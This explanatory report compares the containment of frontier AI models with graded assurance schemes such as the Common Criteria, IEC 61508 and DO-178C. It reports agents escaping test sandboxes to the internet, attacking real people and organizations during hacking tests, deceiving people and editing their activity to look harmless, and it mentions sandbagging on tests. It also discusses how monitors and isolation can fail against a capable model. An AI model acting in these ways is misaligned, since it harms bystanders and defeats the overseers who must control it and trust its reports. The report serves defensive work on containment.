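# Matching the strength of AI containment to what a model could do against it

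## What containment is and what it means to match it to an adversary

An AI laboratory with a new model must decide how strong to make the barriers around it. Current models work as agents. Software around the model lets it run code, open files, browse the internet and call other programs over many steps, often with little supervision. A model learns this work by attempting it, so the laboratory has to supply tools during training, and again when it tests what the trained model can do. Sealing the model off completely would prevent this training and testing, but every tool is also a possible route to something outside the task. Barriers that are too weak for the model leave other people's systems exposed, while barriers stronger than it warrants waste money and time and can spoil a test, because a model with nothing realistic to work on cannot show its full ability.

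Containment uses isolation and monitoring to limit what a model can reach or affect beyond its assigned task. Isolation puts technical barriers, such as separate machines and blocked networks, between the model's workspace and other systems. Engineers call a workspace isolated this way a sandbox. Monitoring means watching the model's actions, and its reasoning where available, so that people or software can intervene.

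Isolation comes in degrees. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, keeps an agent away from the host's other files but may still have an open internet connection. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes a stricter arrangement in which the developer permits only a short list of network destinations and routes that traffic through a gateway it monitors. An air gap is stricter still, with no connection to outside networks. After OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that security experts think standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models best at hacking.

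Monitoring is only as useful as the intervention that follows it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox and kept running for two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Noticing may be the harder part. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

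### The four stages

A laboratory must choose how to contain a model during training, testing, internal deployment (the laboratory's use of the model for its own work) and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the first two together as research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one of OpenAI's stages to the next.

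During training, developers cannot yet count on a model to behave well. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on isolation, and OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access. Training used to attract less attention than release, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

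Internal deployment relies less on isolation and more on monitoring. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems once the company has tested whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. By public release, the model has filters and has finished its safety training, but it also has many users, some malicious, and works on systems that the laboratory does not run.

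Testing is often the most exposed of the four, because testers remove safeguards on purpose. They want to know the most a model could do, and they learn little about that from a model that refuses a task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this works in hacking tests. The institute gave its agents open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse for hacking. Both choices were common practice among evaluators. Together, they meant that a model with some of its safeguards removed was instructed to break into a target while it had a live connection to computers outside the test.

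In 10 of 122 runs of one such exercise in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. None of them broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected AISI but not bystanders on the internet, so a definition of containment has to cover what a model can affect as well as where it can go.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, now gives specific guidance on higher-risk tests in which testers reduce or disable a model's safeguards. Its *Securing AI testing environments* cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards to manage the risk. Telling the model to stay within bounds is still sensible, but containment cannot depend on that instruction.

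A laboratory tests a model to learn how capable it is, but it must choose the containment for the test before it has the result, so it has to work from a forecast. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the industry body's member developers, mentions that planned increases in model size and leading indicators of new capabilities can inform such a forecast. If the forecast is too low, the laboratory will test the model in an environment built for a weaker one.

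### The assumed adversary

The assumed adversary is the attacker that a set of protections has to withstand, described by skill, resources, access and intent. Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying this adversary. A lock that stops a passer-by may delay a professional burglar for only a minute. Similarly, a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain a more capable model this year.

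Skill is the part that has changed fastest. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to assume, when building controls, that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer who accepts that has to treat any small configuration mistake as one the model will probably find.

A human attacker's resources are money, staff and equipment, while a model's are mostly computing power and time, plus persistence in using them. OpenAI found that its earlier models would stop at a barrier in their environment and return to the user, whereas a newer model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying. A barrier that fails once in a thousand attempts is decent protection against an attacker that gives up after three, but poor protection against one that keeps going. Other agents are also a resource, and the US agencies advise developers to limit communication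 between agents to the intended channels.

A developer can limit a trained model's access by choosing which files it can read, which credentials it holds and how soon they expire, but can't temporarily reduce its skill. ASD recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. Restricting access is usually the easiest way to weaken the adversary, but too much restriction stops the model from doing its work.

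Intent causes the most argument. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, objects to news coverage of models that had "gone rogue". It argues that the models did what people had instructed them to do, and that talk of machine intent shifts responsibility away from the humans who disabled the safeguards or isolated the environment badly. This is persuasive as a point about blame, but it fits the British case less well. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. The institute also could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

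Whether a model is merely persistent or pursuing an aim of its own hardly matters for isolation, because a network block has to stop the same traffic either way. It does matter for monitoring, because a model that merely persists doesn't hide its activity, while one that conceals what it is doing may go undetected. The distinction is less clear in practice. When someone publicly challenged one agent in the British test, it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless.

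### Thieves outside and models inside

Safety policies often fail to distinguish between two adversaries. One is an outsider, perhaps a criminal group or a foreign state, who wants to steal the model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other is the model itself, acting from inside the workspace that the laboratory built for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores companies' published policies, quotes a definition that uses "containment" for defenses against both. The definition describes containment measures as "largely information security measures" for controlling access to the model, then adds that, for loss-of-control risks, containment "also includes containing an agentic AI model".

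These jobs need different defenses. An outsider has to gain access, so the defender invests in encryption, physical security and staff vetting. None of those measures stops an agent, which starts with whatever access its task requires, from misusing an internet connection that the laboratory left open. Similarly, a sandbox without a network does little to stop an employee from copying the weights from a storage server.

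A laboratory must estimate a foreign intelligence service's skill from past attacks, but it can test its own model as often as it likes. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

The two overlap in some cases. An agent could copy its own weights outside, and NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to pay particular attention to channels that would allow this. An outsider could also plant instructions for an agent to read and follow. The agencies classify such cases by who directed the agent. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls, and an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed it. So if an agent follows a planted instruction, the action is mainly the outsider's.

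Protection against theft is better established than containment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison of companies' policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found security for model weights in 11 of them and capability thresholds in 9. A company can therefore publish a serious policy on theft without explaining how it would contain the model.

### Strength and assurance

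The strength of a protection is how much its designers built it to withstand, and its assurance is how good the evidence is that it works as designed. Suppose one laboratory isolates its test machines with separate hardware, no network and several layers of locked-down software, but nobody has inspected the setup since engineers built it two years ago. A second laboratory allows traffic through one monitored gateway to a short list of permitted destinations, and a team attacks this setup every week and repairs the weaknesses it finds. The first design is stronger, but somebody may have connected a cable for maintenance a year ago and forgotten it. The setup would then provide almost no protection, and the laboratory would have no way of knowing. The second laboratory's design is weaker, but the weekly attacks show the laboratory roughly how much its setup can withstand.

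Weekly tests show that containment stops the attackers who tried, but they do not strengthen it. If those attackers were weaker than the model, the tests provide little evidence that it would stop the model. OpenAI addresses this by using teams of its own models to try to escape or reach the internet. This brings the test closer to the assumed adversary but also creates a new hazard. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

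*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes using mathematical proof to verify the software layer through which an agent's actions must pass. When a method relies on the model's good behavior, that assumption gets harder to check as models improve. The proof relies instead on the running software matching its formal specification, and the paper argues that this assurance does not weaken as the model grows more capable. The interface must also be narrow, because even a flawless proof provides little containment if the layer lets the agent do nearly anything. The paper's central claim is open to some doubt, since a more capable model is presumably better at finding places where the software doesn't match its specification.

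Developers have begun to collect such evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". ASD (2026) applies the same idea to organizations that use agents but don't develop them, and says that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature.

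### Six questions to ask of any scheme

Engineers and regulators in other fields have used graded levels of protection for decades. Their schemes can be compared with those of AI laboratories on six points: what determines the level, which adversary the designers assume, what the level requires, who checks that it is met, what the scheme costs, and how it has failed.

AI developers usually decide how strictly to contain a model using a trigger, a finding that moves the model to a stricter level of containment. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in the survey's first edition used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model that reaches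 "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, regardless of any plans for release. Anthropic used numbered AI Safety Levels for a time.

Developers use a capability assessment, a judgment of what a model could do if it tried, to determine whether it has crossed such a line. The kind that takes the least work compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that its developer already considers safe. If that is inconclusive, testers can look for a particular skill that experts consider the bottleneck to serious harm, or simulate a large part of an attack from end to end. The Frontier Model Forum's report on these methods does not cover alignment, and a capability trigger likewise does not depend on whether the model would act against its developer's wishes.

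The second question often has no written answer, so the reader has to infer the adversary from the measures. Those measures can be a list, like the US agencies' ten practices, or an outcome that the developer must reach by whatever means. The developer usually still does the checking. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside review tends to come after something has gone wrong, as when AISI said it would work with METR on an independent review of its incident.

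Information about the burden of containment is easier to find than it was a year ago. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for safety monitoring at 20 percent during development. Delays may well be a larger burden. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after monitors caught a research model gaining limited internet access. Britain's AISI stopped its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on October 1 that most evaluation could resume.

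The record of failure is the best check on the other five answers because it can expose an assumption nobody wrote down. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

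## Common Criteria: certifying products against a rated attacker

The Common Criteria is an international standard for judging the security of commercial products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to examine its product, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Evaluators use points to rate how strong an attacker each attack requires. A product passes only if every attack that works against it requires a stronger attacker than the one it has to withstand.

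### From the Orange Book to a common standard

The US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, in 1983 and reissued it as a department standard in 1985. It graded computer systems from D, for those that didn't qualify for a higher grade, up to A1. Each grade specified the security functions a system needed and the evidence its maker had to supply. A C2 system needed individual logins and an audit trail, so that administrators could trace an action to a person. An A1 system needed no functions beyond those of B3, the grade below, but its maker had to support the design with formal mathematical methods.

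A single scale suited a military buyer who wanted more of everything, but it was less suitable for a bank, whose payment cards have few functions but must perform them very reliably. In 1991, European governments published criteria that separated a product's functions from the evidence that they work. According to *cc2022 is here*, by atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories, the US introduced the protection profile (explained below) in 1992, Canada issued its own criteria in 1993, and work on a common standard began that year. The first version came out in 1999.

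A common standard let a vendor pay for one evaluation and sell in many countries. Congress's Government Accountability Office audited the US scheme in *NIAP Benefits and Challenges* (GAO-06-392, 2006) and counted 22 member countries in February 2006. They accepted one another's certificates up to the fourth of the standard's seven levels. The US government began requiring evaluated products for its national security systems in July 2002, which gave vendors a strong reason to take part. Member countries now use the 2022 edition, which Common Criteria's *Publications* lists along with mandatory corrections.

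### What the certificate covers

An evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the vendor describes the product's security functions, the environment it will run in and the level of scrutiny the vendor wants. The vendor can also claim conformance to a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. Government agencies or other users can write these profiles. Common Criteria doesn't require one, and without one the vendor largely decides what the laboratory will check.

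The level of scrutiny, called the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), determines how much evidence the vendor must produce and how much of it the laboratory must examine. Young's *Lecture 80* names the levels. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported that the US scheme had validated 186 products.

| Level | Name | US-validated products, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 5 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 90 |
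| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 33 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 53 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 3 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 0 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 2 |

A higher level gives the buyer more evidence about a product but adds no protection to it. Jonathan Shapiro, then a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, illustrated this in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* with a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could earn EAL4 for software that very reliably paints it red.

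Laboratories attack a product harder at higher levels, so a pass at EAL6 is evidence that the product withstands a stronger attacker than a pass at EAL2 does. But the evidence covers only the functions in the security target. According to GAO, if the laboratory found a flaw in a function, the vendor could withdraw that function from the evaluation and had to fix only the flaws in what remained. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, warned buyers not to judge a product's robustness by its level alone.

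### Scoring an attack

*CEM:2022*, the Common Criteria handbook for evaluators, lists five factors for rating an attack. One is the time taken to find the weakness, develop a method and carry it out.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
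| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Vendors share restricted knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few individuals hold critical knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how much access the attack needs and the risk of getting caught. A "moderate" window means the attack needs less than a month of access and fewer than a hundred copies of the product. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, very expensive or available only through controlled distribution.

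The evaluator adds up the points, and the total puts the attack in one of five bands. The easiest successful attack limits the level the product can earn.

| Total | Attacker needed | Highest level the product can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | EAL7 |

In one of the handbook's examples, a vendor claims that its product withstands a "high" attacker, but an attack worth 21 points breaks it. That total is within the high band, so the product fails. If only an attacker stronger than the one in the vendor's claim could exploit a weakness, evaluators record it as a residual vulnerability instead of failing the product. The record goes in a technical report that the laboratory does not publish.

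An invented example shows how a capable model could affect these scores. Suppose an AI laboratory wants to put a commercial gateway between its test machines and the internet, and the gateway's vendor is seeking EAL4 certification. The evaluator finds a flaw. Exploiting it would take an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with restricted knowledge of the design (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0). The total is 17, which is rated "moderate". EAL4 requires resistance only to an enhanced-basic attacker, so the evaluator records a residual vulnerability and the gateway passes.

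Suppose a model cuts the time needed for the attack to under a day. The score for time falls from 4 points to 0, which lowers the total to 13, or "enhanced-basic". The gateway now fails, even though its code is unchanged.

Other rows would probably change too. An attack that takes under a day may need less than a day of access, which would change the window of opportunity from moderate to easy and lower the total to 10. If the model also lets an untrained person do the expert's part, the total falls to 4, and the gateway can't earn even EAL1.

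How to score the model itself is less obvious. For an outside attacker, a model that anyone can download looks like standard equipment, worth 0 points. A model that its developer keeps in-house looks more like bespoke equipment, worth 7, which would raise the 13-point attack to 20. The handbook tells evaluators to rate the lowest-scoring combination, so they would keep the unaided expert's score of 17. On this reading, the gateway's rating would fall once a comparable model became public. Scarcity does not protect a laboratory containing its own model, because the model is already inside.

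Monitoring and short-lived credentials would count under the window of opportunity. The handbook treats an attack as impossible if, for example, it takes two weeks and the key it targets changes every week. That protection depends on the attacker's speed, so the weekly change would not stop a model that does the two weeks' work in a day.

A weak attacker can succeed through persistence alone. In another of the handbook's examples, a terminal accepts a short numeric code and locks after repeated failures. An attacker limited to 60 guesses an hour would still get in after about 42 hours on average, and the handbook gives this attack a score of 1. An agent built for long tasks could easily keep guessing for that long, though few people would.

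Evaluators award no points for an attacker's motivation. According to the handbook, motivation can be a reason to seek an evaluation and can suggest what skill and resources an attacker might bring, but it is a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack except at the extremes. The table is therefore much like a capability assessment, and a model's intent would not change its score.

The numbers are based on experience. The handbook describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows authorities to adjust them. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, does this for one type of hardware. Scoring attacks one at a time can also make a product look more secure than it is, because one weakness may make another easier to exploit. This matters more against an attacker that can try many combinations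 with little effort.

Attackers can also improve while a certificate is valid, and any residual vulnerabilities remain in the product. For example, the certificate database sec-certs' *Common Criteria* lists a French smart-card product certified in June 2026 whose certificate runs until June 2031. The handbook addresses this problem when a vendor combines components that laboratories have already evaluated. Evaluators can normally skip weaknesses that were public before the earlier evaluation, but must re-examine them if new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

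### Windows 2000 and the ROCA flaw

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4, and Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) described how heavily the company promoted the certificate. Shapiro noted that the evaluators had tested Windows against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which was intended for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile covered accidental or casual attempts to breach security and explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. Shapiro took this to mean that customers shouldn't connect the system to the internet, use email or install software from any developer they didn't fully trust.

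The profile required only EAL3, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*. Microsoft had therefore paid for extra evidence that its product met a weak set of requirements. Shapiro conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed, and that commercial Unix-type systems were no better in this respect. But in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list exchange, Shapiro (2002) also criticized the profile's reference to a "moderate" level of risk, calling such language a form of "grade inflation".

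Shapiro went too far in claiming that an EAL4 evaluation didn't require anyone to examine the software. Laboratories test products as well as read documents, and the current handbook requires them to attempt break-ins. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, made the fairer complaint that people regularly overstate what a level shows about security. That is a reasonable defense of the standard, but it does little to help a buyer who saw "EAL4" in an advertisement.

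The certificate was accurate and the assumption behind it was public, but the assumption didn't match the conditions in which people used Windows. Writing an assumption down therefore isn't enough; somebody also has to compare the assumption with the actual environment and have the authority to refuse the product. AISI made that comparison too late in the case of internet access.

The ROCA flaw of 2017 was a more technical failure, in products with higher certificates. It affected cryptographic chips from the German manufacturer Infineon, which other companies built into identity cards, security tokens and computers. These chips generate pairs of keys, one public and one private, and nobody should be able to calculate the private key from the public one. Infineon's software library chose its keys in a way that gave them a recognizable structure, which made the calculation feasible. CRoCS's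 *ROCA*, the discoverers' own account, traces the flaw in devices certified at EAL5+ back to at least 2012. (The plus sign means that the vendor added some requirements from above that level.)

*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary by the security company RSA, pointed out that an attacker needed only the public key and some processor time. Estonia blocked the affected national identity cards on November 3, 2017, and issued new certificates for them. Officials had found no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

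The handbook's scope may help explain how such a flaw could pass evaluation. Evaluators check whether a product implements its cryptography correctly, but their vulnerability analysis excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. ROCA was close to that boundary, because the flaw was in Infineon's own procedure for choosing RSA keys, not in RSA itself. An evaluator who assumes a highly skilled attacker will still miss a flaw if the rules exclude the attack that exploits it.

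### Who pays the laboratory

Government evaluators examined products themselves under the Orange Book. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to do it. In the US in 2006, vendors could pick any of ten laboratories and negotiate the price. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, long argued that this gives vendors a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory and laboratories a reason to be lenient.

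Shapiro told Route Fifty in 2007 that vendors were already negotiating with evaluators and "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when they didn't get what they wanted. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, added that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because their evaluations were easier than American ones. Mutual recognition strengthens the incentive to seek out lenient evaluators, since a certificate from the most lenient country is valid in all the other participating countries. Neither critic gave figures, so it is hard to know how common the practice was.

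In the US scheme, a government program reviewed the laboratories every year, NIAP reviewed each evaluation before issuing a certificate, and the National Security Agency did the testing for any part of an evaluation above EAL4. But these checks depended on staff, and GAO found that NIAP had lost about ten of its reviewers in fiscal year 2005, while 142 products were in evaluation and a new reviewer took one to two years to train.

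Shapiro's remedy was to publish all the evidence, including the source code, so that customers could confirm a result for themselves. Vendors of proprietary software were unlikely to accept that. AI developers would probably object too, since full details of a sandbox would help anyone trying to defeat it. The obvious compromise is to give an outside assessor access to the details. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for auditors grade how much confidence such an assessment can support. This compromise doesn't settle who chooses the assessor or who pays.

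### Cost, delay and the move to profiles

GAO collected sample costs and durations from laboratories for EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4, the levels most vendors sought. None of the evaluations in its charts cost more than $350,000 or took longer than 25 months. Vendors typically needed about six months beforehand to prepare their documents, and the full cost could be much higher than the laboratories' figures. Shapiro put Microsoft's spending on documentation for Windows 2000 at millions of dollars.

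Delay reduced the value of the certificate. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the products on the approved list weren't the latest versions. Buyers could choose between an older product with a certificate and a newer one without. The complaint has lasted, and the program of the standard's own annual conference, ICCC (2026), advertises a workshop for companies whose certification costs escalate and timelines slip, although its organizers have some interest in making the problem sound serious. AI laboratories could hardly wait a year or more for an evaluation, because the model whose sandbox was being assessed would often be out of use before the evaluation ended.

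Around 2009, NIAP began moving away from levels. It now expects a product to conform to a NIAP-approved profile, which includes specific tests for that type of product. This change addresses several of the complaints. A vendor can no longer write itself an easy security target, and an agency can compare two firewalls because both have passed the same tests. Evaluations should also be shorter, and their results should depend less on the laboratory.

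In sec-certs' database, a Juniper network product that the US scheme certified in June 2026 appears at EAL1, while French smart-card products from the same weeks appear at EAL4+ and EAL5+. Most of the requirements for the Juniper product are in the profile, and the level has become little more than a label, so EAL1 doesn't mean that the US evaluation was cursory.

ISO's technical report on the new edition (2022) calls the two approaches specification-based and attack-based. Europe has kept the attack-based one. The EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme builds on the Common Criteria (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). *One year of EUCC*, by atsec, explains that the older national schemes in the EU could not issue new certificates from March 2026. The EU scheme's labels are a little confusing, because a product that withstands a "moderate" attacker counts as "high" assurance.

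The American approach seems sensible for ordinary network equipment. It looks riskier for containing a capable model, because a fixed list of tests covers only the attacks its writers thought of, and the model may find others. An attack-based evaluation requires someone to search for new attacks, but its result depends on the skill of that person or of the evaluators' model.

### What certification achieved

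Defenders of Common Criteria have better evidence than its critics imply. NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly all the products they evaluated, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software, which would presumably benefit their unevaluated products too. Fifteen of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported some benefit, most often help in deciding what to buy.

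Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, interviewed a former evaluation engineer named Smith, who had no doubt that such schemes produce more secure products but was unsure whether vendors got enough for their money. Paller's objection was also mainly about price. Paller told Route Fifty that an evaluation costing $10,000 and taking a few weeks would be fine, but that a company spending millions should put the money into the product.

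Nobody could settle the argument, because NIAP hadn't collected the data. The laboratories knew what they had found and what the vendors had fixed, but non-disclosure agreements barred them from sharing this. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, which wouldn't have to identify any product, and the Defense Department agreed. More than a year later, Shapiro said he would be "extremely happy" to see evidence that the scheme worked, but he still hadn't found any.

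## Safety integrity levels in industry and aviation: strictness set by the harm

The Common Criteria grades a product by the attacker it can withstand, without considering how much damage a successful attack would do. Engineers in the chemical industry and aviation instead work out the worst that could happen if a system failed, and set stricter requirements where the result would be worse. An AI laboratory could do part of this before testing a model, because it knows what its test machines connect to even when it doesn't know how capable the model is.

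### Four levels for industrial plant

IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic protection systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. The range applies to the chance of failing when needed for equipment that acts only in an emergency, and to dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works continuously.

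| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

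Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the protection to the risk they will tolerate. Suppose a tank would explode once every ten years without a shutdown system, and the company will tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years. The shutdown system has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which is SIL 3. If the company adds a mechanical relief valve that deals with nine emergencies in ten, the shutdown system only has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, and SIL 2 is enough. This calculation assumes that the valve and the shutdown system don't tend to fail together.

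Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, so they can calculate whether a valve and its sensor meet the target. Software instead fails whenever an input triggers a fault that has been in the code since it was written. IEC 61508 therefore recommends stricter software development methods at higher safety integrity levels.

### Five levels for aircraft software

Certification authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) use DO-178C, a document completed in 2011, to approve the software in commercial aircraft. The manufacturer first carries out a functional hazard assessment, which classifies each possible failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. That classification determines the software level, which in turn determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

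| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest accepted chance per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, independently checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: less control or a heavier crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
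| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern testing. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B they must also take every decision in the program both ways, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The probabilities in the table come from separate FAA guidance on aircraft systems and don't cover software faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the requirement for airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, "excluding software faults". A Level A approval therefore means that the developer met 71 objectives, not that anyone has measured how often the software fails.

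Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even with a target of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. An airliner has many critical systems, so a much looser target would mean regular crashes.

### No opponent

Failure rates like these make sense only if nobody is choosing the inputs. A fault triggered by one input in a trillion will rarely affect an aircraft, but an attacker who knows about it can supply that input every time. Aviation covers deliberate attacks in separate standards. A network gateway that has blocked stray traffic for ten years may still fail on the first day against a model that searches for the one request the gateway mishandles.

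Grading containment by harm has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of the attacker's skill, which is usually the least certain part of the assessment. For example, a laboratory could isolate a test machine more strictly because the machine shares a network with the model's weights, whichever model the laboratory is testing. Capability still matters, because the harm from an escape depends on what the model could do afterwards.

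### Why testing can't show the highest levels

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing. A laboratory testing ten copies at once would expect to wait a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be about 114 years, and a single failure would be very weak evidence of the true rate.

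A tester could instead run the system and hope to see no failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−λt). This falls to 5 percent when λt is about 3. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the tester therefore needs about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving another million. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure,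 which would take the fleet of 1,000 aircraft in their example about 300 years.

One of two shortcuts that looked promising is to track how reliability improves as developers remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experimental program and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

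The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. AI laboratories that use several monitors should expect the same problem, because monitors built on similar models may well miss the same action.

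Mathematical proof has a different limit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Essentially the same doubt applies to proofs of containment software.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in a follow-up newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but said that confidence then depends on whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case. Where they can do so, a developer who only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

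According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary of the approach of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, nobody could prove the required failure rate, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They admit that some people called this summary a caricature.

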